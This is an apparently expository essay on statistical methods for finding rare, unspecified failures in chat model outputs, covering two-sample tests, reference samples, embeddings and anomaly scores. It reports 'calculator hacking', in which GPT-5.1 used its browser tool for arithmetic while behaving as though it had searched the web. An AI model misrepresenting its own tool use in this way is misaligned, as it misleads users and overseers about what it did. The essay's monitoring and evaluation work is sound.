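# Finding Rare, Localised Failures in the Outputs of Generative Models Without Specifying the Failure in Advance

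## What a rare, localised failure is and why ordinary testing misses it

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other outputs, usually in answer to a prompt. A model that works well on nearly every prompt can still have a fault that appears in one answer in ten thousand, or one in ten million. When faulty answers share a cause, they tend to look alike. Physicists and statisticians have developed methods that search for these clusters of similar outputs without a description of the fault. The methods compare a sample of outputs with a second sample that shows normal behaviour, and identify where the two differ.

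Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe one such fault, "calculator hacking", in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a web search. The fault was most common in GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In the next two models they studied, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the researchers counted it in 11 and 35 of every 100,000 assistant turns, respectively. Before GPT-5.1, nobody had thought to test for it.

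Calculator hacking is a localised failure. Its bad outputs resemble one another and so occupy a small part of the space of possible outputs. A slight loss of accuracy across every subject would not be localised. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case that clearly shows how much localisation matters. OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins into their metaphors. Responses written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. An average over all traffic hides most of that difference.

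### Detecting, measuring and discovering

Testing for rare failures can mean any of three jobs. One is to detect a failure that somebody has already described. In August 2025 a misconfigured server caused Claude, Anthropic's model, to insert Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks did not catch the degradation from this bug and two others that overlapped with it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test is simple to write once somebody has described the fault.

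Another task is to estimate how often a described failure will occur. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* does this by extrapolating from hundreds of queries to tens of thousands. The tester knows what to count, but the estimate is difficult because the failure is rare.

The remaining job is to find a failure that nobody has described. The tester has no definition to give a grader and no examples to train a classifier on. Williams and colleagues separate this job from measurement. They take real conversations from an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and audit the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour before fixing the list of categories whose rates they will estimate. A retrospective test showed that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They rightly call this evidence limited, because it rests on one behaviour,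 and a relatively common one.

### Why sampling and reading is not enough

The obvious approach is to draw many outputs and read them. If each output has probability p of showing the failure and the tester draws n outputs independently, all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True rate of the failure | Chance with 1,000 outputs | Chance with 100,000 outputs | Chance with 1,000,000 outputs |
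|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The formula implies that n must be about 3/p for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, likewise report that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of catching something whose true rate is about 0.003%. Anthropic contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with a deployed model that might handle billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure with a rate of one in ten million would happen about 100 times a day, yet a tester who draws a million samples has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

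More computing power produces more samples, so spending more money can solve this part of the problem, at least down to some failure rate. Noticing the failure in those samples is harder. A person who spent one minute on each output would need more than 16,000 hours to read a million of them, about eight years of full-time work, and would then have to connect an odd answer from the first year with another from the sixth. A single mention of a goblin in an answer is charming, and it becomes a fault only when goblins appear too often.

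Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, Williams and colleagues registered a plan that assumed their audit would recognise a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and a 5% overall risk of missing any of them. With about 700,000 conversations, the rarest failure they could expect to find had a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. If one sighting had been enough, the limit would have been about one in 130,000. The need to recognise a failure as well as sample it therefore raises the lowest detectable rate nearly fourfold, even on the generous assumption that the audit never overlooks a type that has appeared ten times.

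Software can read the outputs, but a classifier trained on known harms is built to detect those harms. A harassment detector, for example, would not flag a polite answer based on a bogus web search. A capable language model with broader instructions does better. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) gave such models ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and asked whether the assistant had done anything to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The judging models also found problems that no one had listed for them, including some that users appeared not to have noticed. The results depended heavily on which model was the judge. GPT-5 outperformed the older o3, which outperformed the still older o1, and Sheahan concludes that o1 was not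 good enough for this task.

This method makes real progress on finding unknown failures, and it is probably worth trying for anyone with access to conversations and a strong model. But the judge still has to find something wrong within an individual conversation before any clustering begins. In one of Sheahan's cases, an assistant ended eight turns in a row with the same offer of further help. Each offer was unobjectionable by itself, but a judge could detect the repetition because all eight were in one conversation. If the same eight offers had been spread across eight users, no single conversation would have shown the repetition.

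### Comparing two samples

A comparison of samples needs no verdict on any single output. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review of such methods, distinguish an outlier, which is one data point that looks atypical by itself, from a collective anomaly, a surplus of points each of which may look ordinary. They write the distribution of the data as a mixture:

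p_data(z) = (1 − λ) p_b(z) + λ p_s(z)

For a generative model, z is the set of numbers or labels that describe an output. The distribution of normal outputs is p_b, the distribution of failures is p_s, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of outputs that are failures. The tester knows neither p_s nor λ, and usually knows p_b only through examples. The formula covers failures that add something to the outputs. It fits deficits less well, such as when a model stops giving a warning it should give.

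The examples of normal behaviour form the reference sample, and the outputs being checked form the test sample. A two-sample test assesses whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did.

Suppose each sample holds 100,000 outputs, and a region the tester chose beforehand contains 10 outputs from the reference sample and 30 from the test sample. If nothing is wrong (the null hypothesis), each of those 40 outputs was equally likely to come from either sample, so the chance that 30 or more came from the test sample is the same as the chance of 30 or more heads in 40 coin tosses, which is 0.0011. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing is wrong. People often mistake it for the probability that nothing is wrong.

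Most tests use a test statistic more elaborate than a count. This is a number t that grows as the samples disagree, and the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. Often no formula gives this. Amram and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a permutation test. The tester pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "reference" and "test" at random, recomputes t, and repeats this many times. The share of shuffles in which t is at least as large as the observed value estimates the p-value. A tester with a trustworthy source of normal outputs can instead compute t on fresh pairs of failure-free samples.

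Physicists convert p-values into "sigma", the number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. The conversion is Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ⁻¹ turns a cumulative probability into a distance from the mean of a standard normal curve. A p-value of 0.0011 is 3.1 sigma. Five sigma, the usual threshold for claiming a new particle, is a p-value of about one in 3.5 million.

The tester also sets a threshold before looking at the data. This fixes the false-positive rate, which is the share of failure-free comparisons that will cross the threshold anyway. At three sigma, the rate is about 0.00135. Power is the probability that the test detects a failure that is present. In the example, if the failure adds 20 outputs per 100,000 to a region that normally holds 10, a test at three sigma catches it only about half the time. Doubling the sample sizes raises the power to roughly nine in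 ten. If a test with low power finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound. These figures assume one region, chosen in advance. A tester who searches thousands of regions and reports the most striking one has to correct for the search.

### What "model-independent" promises

Particle physicists developed these searches because they faced a problem of the same form. A collider produces enormous numbers of particle collisions, nearly all of which fit the established theory, the Standard Model. An unknown particle would add a small group of similar events among them. Experiments at the Tevatron and HERA colliders, and later at the Large Hadron Collider, sorted collisions into hundreds or thousands of types and compared each with simulation. As Malone recounts in *AI's black box problem*, physicists have since begun to use machine learning to learn what ordinary collisions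 look like and flag departures. One such search, published by the ATLAS experiment in 2024, found no significant deviation. Searches of this kind have a long record of careful statistics, but none has yet found a new particle. Chatbot testers have no theory of normal answers comparable to the Standard Model, though they can at least ask a chatbot for more answers.

The "model" in "model-independent" is a model of the thing sought, so a physicist can run such a search without specifying the particle, and a tester of a generative model can run one without specifying the failure. Leaving the failure unspecified can reduce the power to detect it. When the normal distribution and the failure's distribution are both fully known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the most powerful test, which uses the ratio of the data's likelihood with the failure to its likelihood without it. A failure that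 can be described exactly is therefore better tested for directly. Amram and colleagues also cite a proof that no test can have power against every possible deviation, so every model-independent search will miss some kinds of deviation.

Which failures a search misses depends on the reference, the representation of the outputs and the size of the regions compared, all of which the tester has to choose. Someone who looked for faults in GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 as the reference would have found less calculator hacking in the newer model, and so no excess to investigate. If the tester represents each output only by the text of its final answer, the comparison cannot detect the misused browser call. The search also has to assume roughly how concentrated the failures are, as physicists' "bump hunts" do when they assume that a new particle shows up as a compact excess in a chosen variable such as mass.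 Regions much larger than the cluster of failures hide it among normal outputs, and regions much smaller split it into ones and twos.

### Fraction and separability

Which methods have a chance of finding a rare failure depends mostly on the anomaly fraction and separability. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) use these as the axes of a map in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*. The anomaly fraction, λ in the mixture formula, is the number of anomalous points divided by the total number of points. Separability is how well the representation distinguishes anomalous points from normal ones, which they measure as the accuracy of a classifier trained on labelled examples of both.

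A rough calculation shows how failure rate and separability trade off. Let λ be the share of outputs that are failures, and let b be the share of normal outputs that fall in the same region as the failures, so that better separability means a smaller b. Among n outputs, the region holds nλ failures and about nb normal outputs, and the normal count fluctuates by about √(nb). If the reference sample is large enough to ignore its own fluctuations, the excess is about λ√(n/b) standard deviations.

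At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 outputs would contain about ten failures. Whether they stand out depends on b, the share of normal outputs that fall in the same region of the representation. If b is one in 100,000, the ten failures sit beside about one normal output and are easy to notice. Thai script in an English answer is probably a failure of this kind, provided the representation records the script. If b is one in 100, the failures sit among about 1,000 normal outputs, a number that varies by about 32 by chance, so ten extra are too few to stand out. The tester would need nine million outputs to detect them at three sigma. The required sample size is proportional to b and inversely proportional to the square of the failure rate, so halving the failure rate would raise it to 36 million. A better representation can lower b, which is one reason to work on it before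 paying for more samples.

Grosso and colleagues match detection methods to how common anomalies are and how far they lie from normal data. When anomalies make up a large fraction of the test sample, an ordinary classifier trained to tell the test sample from the reference sample can learn the difference. When anomalies lie far out in the tails of the normal data, distance-based methods suffice, and examining one output at a time may be enough. The hard case is failures that are both rare and embedded among normal outputs. For these they built SparKer, which fits a handful of small regions to the places where the samples differ. They argue that the hard case matters more as models mature, because developers account for the easily separable anomalies first. That seems right for generative models too, if only because users complain about failures that stand out.

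Nobody can measure either of the map's coordinates without knowing which outputs are the anomalies, as its makers acknowledge. Separability also depends on both the failure and the representation, so the same fault can be obvious in a log of tool calls and invisible in a summary of the answer's topic. A tester who starts without a description of the failure cannot know which part of the map applies, which is a practical reason to follow the advice of Amram and colleagues and run several searches with different assumptions.

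## Choosing the prompts, the reference sample and the representation

Testers make most of the assumptions in a search while they are still collecting data. They choose the prompts first, because a chat model needs a prompt to produce any output.

### Many prompts or many replies

A tester who can collect 100,000 replies could give the model 100 prompts 1,000 times each, or 100,000 different prompts once each. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is vulnerable, and the model fails in one out of ten replies to a vulnerable prompt. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, so both designs produce one failure on average. The sample of 100,000 prompts would include about ten vulnerable ones and have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. The sample of 100 prompts has a 99% chance of including no vulnerable prompt, in which case repeating the prompts can't reveal the failure. In the other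 1% of cases, the tester would see about 100 failures on the same prompt, which would be easy to notice.

Varied prompts are better for finding failures that depend on what the user asks. If a failure can occur with any prompt, as with a server fault, it is easier to separate from normal replies when one prompt is sampled repeatedly, because normal replies to the same prompt resemble one another and fewer of them fall near a strange reply.

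A tester can get prompts that resemble real use by replaying recent conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. They left out business customers, traffic from programmers' own applications, OpenAI's coding agent and every conversation with an attached file, so they could not have found a failure that happens only when somebody uploads a spreadsheet. They also generated only one reply per conversation, so they would mostly miss faults that develop over several turns as the user and the model react to each other. However, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

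Researchers outside the large companies can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in deployment. Across all the failures they tracked, rates on WildChat were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in deployment. But for the six categories closest to agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That isn't surprising, because about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user turns, and 3% were only a greeting.

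### Why both samples need the same prompts

Whatever the prompts are, both samples need the same mixture of them. The distribution of outputs is

p(z) = Σₓ π(x) p(z | x)

where π(x) is the share of prompts that are of kind x, and p(z | x) is the distribution of the model's outputs for that kind. If the shares π(x) differ between the samples, the outputs will usually differ too, even if the same model wrote both.

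Suppose Portuguese prompts make up 1% of those used for the reference sample and 1.2% of those used for the test sample. With 100,000 outputs in each sample, the region of Portuguese replies contains about 1,000 reference outputs and 1,200 test outputs. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √2,200, or 47. The difference of 200 is therefore a 4.3-sigma excess, even though nothing is wrong with the model. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the same mismatch produces an excess of more than 13 sigma with a million outputs in each sample.

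*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a detector built only from safe examples flags harmless text on unfamiliar topics. The detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 5% of safe examples similar to those it had learned from. When it was given two kinds of harmless text missing from its training data, commonsense sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help, it flagged between 12% and 92% of them, depending on the language model. The detector scores examples one at a time, but a comparison of samples has the same weakness. A difference in maximum reply length causes a similar problem, because the sample with the lower maximum will contain a cluster of replies that stop mid-sentence, and the search will find them.

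The simplest remedy is to give both models the same prompts. In a permutation test, the tester can then shuffle the model labels within each prompt, so that every shuffled sample keeps the same mixture of prompts.

Both samples should come from the same environment, even when their prompts are identical. Otherwise, a tester who compares simulated replies from a new model with logged replies from an old one may mostly find flaws in the simulator. Williams and colleagues separated the errors in their forecasts for GPT-5.4 into a part that came from using older conversations and a part that came from differences between their simulation and the real product. The simulation differences caused most of the error in the forecasts that were furthest off. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which they predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 turns and later measured at 35.2. With a perfect simulation,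 their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Where the reference sample comes from

An earlier version of the same model is the most convenient reference. An excess then means that something changed between versions, which may be a fault or an intended improvement. The comparison misses faults that the new version inherited and produces at the same rate. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, nine changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If a failure rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 replies, in a region that contains nothing else, then with 100,000 replies from each model the excess is 5, and the typical chance variation, √25, is also 5. The tester would need about 900,000 replies from each model to reach three sigma.

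Using a model from another developer as the reference can reveal inherited faults, provided that the two developers did not make the same mistake, but it also reveals every difference in style. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares three recent models with nine others on 1,000 chat prompts to find what is peculiar to each of the three. The reported differences include clarifying ambiguous questions and inviting further interaction, by margins of 20% and 46%. Neither is a failure, and a tester would have to sort through many such differences to find a rare fault. Pooling several models into one reference helps somewhat, because a habit of the tested model stands out less if some of the reference models share it. A factual error that every model learned from the same web pages would still stay hidden.

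Human-written answers would expose some of those shared errors, though not the ones that people commonly make. But a chat model's replies differ from people's nearly everywhere in length, layout and vocabulary, so a test on the two samples would easily reject the null hypothesis and reveal little about a cluster of ten bad replies. Photographs may be a better reference for image generators, which are often meant to imitate them.

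A reference sample of outputs that someone has already checked comes closest to what the tester wants. If a kind of output is more common in the test sample, the checkers rejected it or never saw it, so only the failures they overlooked stay hidden. But checking is slow, so these references tend to be small. Checking can also leave the two samples with different mixes of prompts. If reviewers throw out most replies about medication, good replies about medication will look like an excess in the test sample. Replacing each rejected reply with another reply to the same prompt keeps the prompts matched.

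An earlier version of the model and an unrelated model make a sensible pair of references when both are available, because comparisons with them are unlikely to miss the same failures.

### Contamination and size

Any reference may contain the very failure that the tester is looking for. The rough estimate given earlier put the excess at λ√(n/b) standard deviations, where λ is the failure rate, n the number of outputs and b the share of normal outputs in the failure's region. If the reference contains the same failure at a rate λ_ref, the excess shrinks to

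(λ − λ_ref)√(n/b)

A reference sample with half the failure rate of the test sample quadruples the number of outputs the tester needs. If the two rates are equal, the tester can't detect the failure with any number of outputs.

Testers can't filter failures out of the reference sample without knowing what they look like, but they can avoid collecting the sample under conditions likely to produce the same failures. Claude's stray Thai characters, for example, would also have appeared in a reference sample from the same servers in the same week, but would have been less likely to appear in one from another month or another set of machines.

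The reference should also be larger than the test sample, because its counts fluctuate too. Counts of rare outputs approximately follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, as Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERaiPHY*, a statistical primer for physicists. If a region normally holds μ test outputs and the reference is k times as large as the test sample, the difference between the test count and the scaled reference count has variance μ + μ/k. A reference of equal size doubles the variance, while one ten times as large adds only 10%. In the earlier example of 30 test outputs against 10 reference outputs, a reference ten times as large, with 100 outputs in the region, would raise the result from 3.1 to 4.7 sigma. A large reference also lets the tester fit the representation on one part and make the comparison on another.

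### How to describe an output

A search can localise a failure only if the representation puts the failures where few normal outputs fall. The simplest representation is a list of measured properties, such as the length of a reply, its language, the number of tool calls or whether it is a refusal. Another such property is the worsening mood that OpenAI looked for in users. These properties are easy to compute and interpret, but they cover only what somebody thought to measure.

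An embedding covers more. It is a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from a text or an image, so that similar items get similar numbers. The network's training determines which items count as similar. A network trained to match texts by topic may give almost the same numbers to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

In *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC*, Genovese, Ploner and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of representation matters in simulated particle collisions. They trained embeddings on twelve known kinds of collision and tested whether an anomaly score computed from each embedding would pick out kinds they had held back, including the production of two Higgs bosons. At a threshold that let through 10% of the main background, the score caught 97% of the Higgs pairs with an embedding of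 256 numbers, but only 65% with a different embedding of 32 numbers. Raw measurements gave 77%, so a learned representation can be worse than none. Embeddings trained with labels for the known kinds of collision generally did better than those trained without them. A tester of chat models could similarly train an embedding to distinguish known kinds of normal reply, though the collision results may not carry over to text.

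Changing the network can also change what a search finds. In *Searching for Anomalies with Foundation Models*, Mikuni and Nachman (2026) used a pre-trained network to select about 1,000 unusual collisions from real data, then repeated the analysis with a network about 250 times larger, trained on the same data. The selection changed considerably. Their estimate of ordinary collisions fitted the small network's selection well but the large network's badly, because the latter had an unexpected bump. Higgs pairs could explain the bump only if there were about 4,000 times as many as theory predicts. They present the bump as an unexplained discrepancy and invite others to scrutinise it. It could be due to a flaw in the method, and a chatbot tester who found an excess with only one of two embeddings would have much the same difficulty telling a real failure from a flaw in the method.

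### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, may contain information that does not appear in the text. Using them requires access to the model's internals. Their scale also differs between models. Chen and colleagues needed a threshold of 19 on one model and 2,094 on another for the same rate of false alarms. To compare two models, a tester should run both sets of replies through a single fixed model and record that model's activations.

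A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations in a form that is easier to interpret. It is a small neural network with two halves. The encoder E turns a list of activations a into a much longer list of features, E(a), and the decoder D tries to rebuild a from the features. Training minimises

‖a − D(E(a))‖² + c‖E(a)‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the features' values times a constant c, and it pushes most features to zero for any given text. In some of the models Chen and colleagues studied, about 4,000 activations become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, so we may be able to describe a difference between samples in terms of those concepts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares chat models this way, by finding features that are active more often in one model's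 replies.

Irrelevant numbers in such long lists make failures harder to find. Suppose failures differ from normal outputs by five standard deviations in one property and not at all in the others. If a tester measures d independent properties, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of a normal output from the average is about d, and varies by about √(2d). The failure adds 25 to this squared distance. With ten properties, that is 5.6 times the usual variation and easy to see, but with 10,000 it is less than a fifth of the usual variation.

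Chen and colleagues deal with this by ignoring most of the features. They argue that similar texts share a small set of active features, which they call local sparsity. Their simpler method sorts safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps the 25 to 400 most frequently active features. It scores a new example by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, using only those features. For each of six language models, they collected about 206,000 safe examples and held back a fifth for testing. The unsafe examples were harmful requests, hateful language and attacks designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

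They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. The method averaged 0.904 on the five larger models. Ignoring most features raised the AUROC by 0.119 on one model and 0.090 on another, and changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four. But keeping too few features sometimes lowered it sharply. On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.915 with 200 features and 0.378, below chance, with 50.

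These results are stronger evidence that irrelevant dimensions do harm than that a sparse autoencoder is necessary. A standard Gaussian mixture model fitted to the raw activations scored 0.903. Picking the most active features separately for each cluster should suit the researchers' theory better, but the average fell to 0.790. A more elaborate method that learned a selection for each cluster reached 0.909. The researchers also chose their settings by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples that a tester looking for an unknown failure doesn't have. The unsafe examples weren't rare either, since there were about 314,000 for each model.

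The study is also designed to score inputs, using activations rather than the text of outputs. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the model's reply, so the reply has some influence on the score. But in much of the data, "unsafe" describes what the user wrote, and a strange question could get a high score even if the model answered it properly.

On each model, between two and nine clusters held half of the unsafe examples, so they were concentrated in a small part of the representation. Harmless examples on new topics were at least as concentrated, in different clusters. A compact excess could therefore be either unsafe or harmless. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe examples mostly activated the same features at different strengths, so a comparison that only counts how often each feature is active could miss the difference.

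Someone then has to work out what a compact group of flagged outputs has in common. Genovese and colleagues divide the embedding space into regions and describe each region by eight readable measurements, such as the number of particles of a given type. They assign the flagged collisions to regions and rank the measurements by how strongly they separate those collisions from normal ones in the same region. They also check which measurements rise and fall with the anomaly score. For a hypothetical particle that decays into many muons, 88% of the flagged collisions fell into one of the seven regions, and the number of muons and electrons best separated them from normal collisions there. The score, however, followed the total energy and mass of the particle jets more closely, so a tester who explained the group by whatever drove the score would have described it wrongly. The demonstration was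 easier than a real search, because the researchers knew which simulated collisions were the signal and left the flagged normal ones out of the group.

### A set-up for a chat model

Suppose a tester wants to compare a new chat model with the version it will replace. The tester draws 100,000 conversations from recent traffic, cuts each off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write one reply to each. These replies are the test sample. The old model writes four replies to each prompt. Three of the four go into a reference sample of 300,000, matched to the test sample prompt by prompt. The fourth goes into a dummy test sample. Because the old model wrote both sides of that comparison, an excess there comes from chance or from a mistake in the set-up. An unrelated model answers the same prompts, to expose failures that both versions share. For failures that can occur on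 any prompt, the old and new models also answer 100 common prompts 1,000 times each.

The tester gives every model the same system prompt, tools, tool behaviour, safety filters, length limit and sampling settings. The same version of one embedding network processes all the replies.

For each reply, the tester stores the prompt, the full text, every tool call with its result, the reason the reply ended and the server that produced it. The model's written reasoning is also worth keeping when available. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from their judging model, the average error in their predicted failure rates rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for replies that concealed uncertainty. A complete log lets the tester compute simple properties and embeddings later, and try another representation without generating the replies again.

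Calculator hacking illustrates what this set-up could find. At the rates measured in real use, the reference sample of 300,000 replies from GPT-5.2 would contain about 33 cases, which predicts about 11 in a test sample of 100,000. The 100,000 test replies from GPT-5.4 would contain about 35. If the representation isolates browser calls that do arithmetic, that is an excess of about 4.6 sigma in a region chosen beforehand. At the rate in Williams and colleagues' simulation, however, the test sample would contain only about two cases. For a fault like this one, making the tools more realistic would probably help more than collecting another million replies.

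## Scoring outputs one at a time

The simplest search gives every test output an anomaly score, a number meant to be higher for less normal outputs. The tester then reads the outputs with the highest scores. Four common methods compute the score by comparing each output with the reference sample or with a model fitted to it.

### Distance, density, typicality and reconstruction

The most direct score is the distance from an output's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference embeddings. This works if failures lie in sparsely populated parts of the representation. The choice of k matters when the reference contains some of the same failures. With k = 1, a single failure in the reference gives every similar test output a low score. The reference of 300,000 replies described above would contain about 33 cases of calculator hacking, so if those cases lie close together, k would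 have to be larger than 33 for a new case to look isolated.

A density score replaces distances with a fitted probability density p(x) and uses −log p(x), which is large where the density is low. Like a distance score, it works if failures lie where normal outputs are sparse. But the fitted densities can be badly misleading. Researchers have found that image models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, fail to flag pictures of house numbers as outliers.

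Typicality is an attempt to deal with an oddity of high-dimensional data. If an output consists of D independent standard normal numbers, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly all outputs lie at a distance of about √D from that point. The most probable point is therefore a very unusual one. A typicality score for a single output is

|−log p(x) − H|

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log p(x) over normal outputs. It flags densities that are too high as well as too low. A reply that repeats one word hundreds of times might be a failure of the first kind, because a language model can find each repetition easy to predict. Typicality misses failures whose density is about average.

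The remaining score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each output x into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it as x′. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x′‖². Developers train the network only on normal outputs, hoping that failures won't fit the patterns it has learned to compress. This is reasonable only if failures are harder to compress than normal outputs. Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, point out that this score can find the complex sprays of particles from top quarks among simpler, ordinary sprays, but can't find the simpler sprays among the complex ones. For the same reason, the score could miss a chat model that started to give the same bland sentence instead of detailed answers.

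Das and colleagues study a modified version, the normalised autoencoder, which ties the error E(x) to a density:

p(x) = e^(−E(x)/T) / Z

T is a constant and Z makes the total probability equal to one. Training lowers the error on real data and raises it on artificial points drawn from the network's own density, so the network can't learn to reconstruct every input. In a two-dimensional test with a known density, the learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979. This formulation gives the reconstruction error a statistical meaning, but also makes it a density score.

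### How well the scores work on text

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared ten detection methods on twelve text collections, each embedded in 33 ways. They trained each method on one class of text, then tested whether it gave other classes higher scores. More elaborate neural methods had no advantage over simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance.

The results depended much more on what made a text anomalous. On five tasks where one category of Wikipedia entry was normal and other categories were anomalies, the best embeddings had average AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. In one collection of film reviews, where positive reviews were normal and negative ones were anomalies, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The embeddings presumably put reviews of similar films close together whether or not the reviewer liked the film.

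A difference in topic was not always enough to separate anomalies from normal text either. When posts from 19 online newsgroups were treated as normal and for-sale notices from a twentieth as anomalous, no embedding averaged more than 0.72. A chat model's normal replies cover far more than 19 topics, so I expect many of its failures to have normal neighbours too.

### A density changes with the coordinates

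A density is an amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume, so its value depends on how the tester measures x. Suppose the median reply has 200 words, and the natural logarithm of reply length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the tester measures length on the logarithmic scale, the density at 500 words is about nine times the density at 20 words, so the 20-word reply looks more anomalous. If the tester measures length in words, the density at 20 words is about 2.7 times the density at 500, so the 500-word reply does. Both calculations use the correct distribution of the same replies.

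The reversal follows from the formula for a change of variable. Let z = f(x), where f is smooth and increasing. A small interval contains the same outputs whichever variable describes it, so p_Z(z) dz = p_X(x) dx, and therefore

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / f′(x)

The density falls where f stretches the axis and rises where f compresses it. For the logarithm, f′(x) = 1/x, so changing from word count to log word count multiplies the density at 500 words by 500 and at 20 words by only 20.

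Le Lan and Dinh (2021) give the extreme case of this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Let z = f(x), where f is the cumulative distribution function of x, which gives the share of normal outputs below each value. The derivative of f is p_X(x), so the new density is p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and every output has the same density score. The typicality score fails too, because the log-density and the entropy are both zero. No information is lost, since z can be converted back into x.

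A different f can produce any ranking. For a continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number, we can choose f so that f′(x) = p_X(x)/s(x). The new density at each output is then s(x), and s can be high for anomalies and low for normal outputs. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to many dimensions by changing only one coordinate.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that, with unlimited data, a reversible change in how we describe an output should not affect whether it is anomalous. One could reject this principle, because choosing a description is a legitimate way to use what one knows about failures. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely pick coordinates designed to defeat their own search, but testers often inherit coordinates that nobody chose for finding failures. An embedding network, for example, stretches some differences between texts and compresses others according to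 the task its developers trained it for. I think density scores are still usable, but a tester who improves the density model without questioning the embedding may miss the real problem.

The formula applies to continuous descriptions such as embeddings. A language model gives text a probability rather than a density, and a reversible relabelling leaves probabilities unchanged. The probabilities still depend on which texts count as the same output, for example whether two spellings of a word are treated as different.

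*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) tested the argument on trained networks. The normal points had two coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, and the anomalies had a mean of 1 instead of 0 in both. An autoencoder and a density model each separated the two groups reasonably well. When the researchers replaced each coordinate with the value of its cumulative distribution function, both methods failed. When they used tanh(x + 2) instead, both methods systematically gave the anomalies lower scores than the normal points. These examples were contrived to be extreme, and the effect was smaller but not negligible with more realistic measurements of simulated particle collisions.

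### Ordinary outputs that occur too often

Even with good coordinates, the scores above miss collective anomalies, such as the surplus of goblins. Each score depends only on the output being scored and the reference, so a reply gets the same score whether the test sample contains one like it or a thousand.

Kasieczka and colleagues call such anomalies overdense, because their density is high relative to the normal density. They note that a score based on rarity may miss them when they lie in the middle of the normal data, no matter how many the sample contains.

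### Better coordinates, likelihood ratios and localised scores

Changing the embedding can greatly improve detection. In one of Xiao and Fan's tasks, the normal texts were emails from two busy accounts at the energy company Enron, and the anomalies were emails from accounts with only one message. The average AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 depending on the embedding. But the embedding that scored 0.90 scored only 0.75 on one of the Wikipedia tasks, where another scored 0.91. Without labelled failures, a tester can't tell which of the two to use.

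A likelihood ratio removes the dependence on coordinates. The score becomes

r(x) = p_test(x) / p_ref(x)

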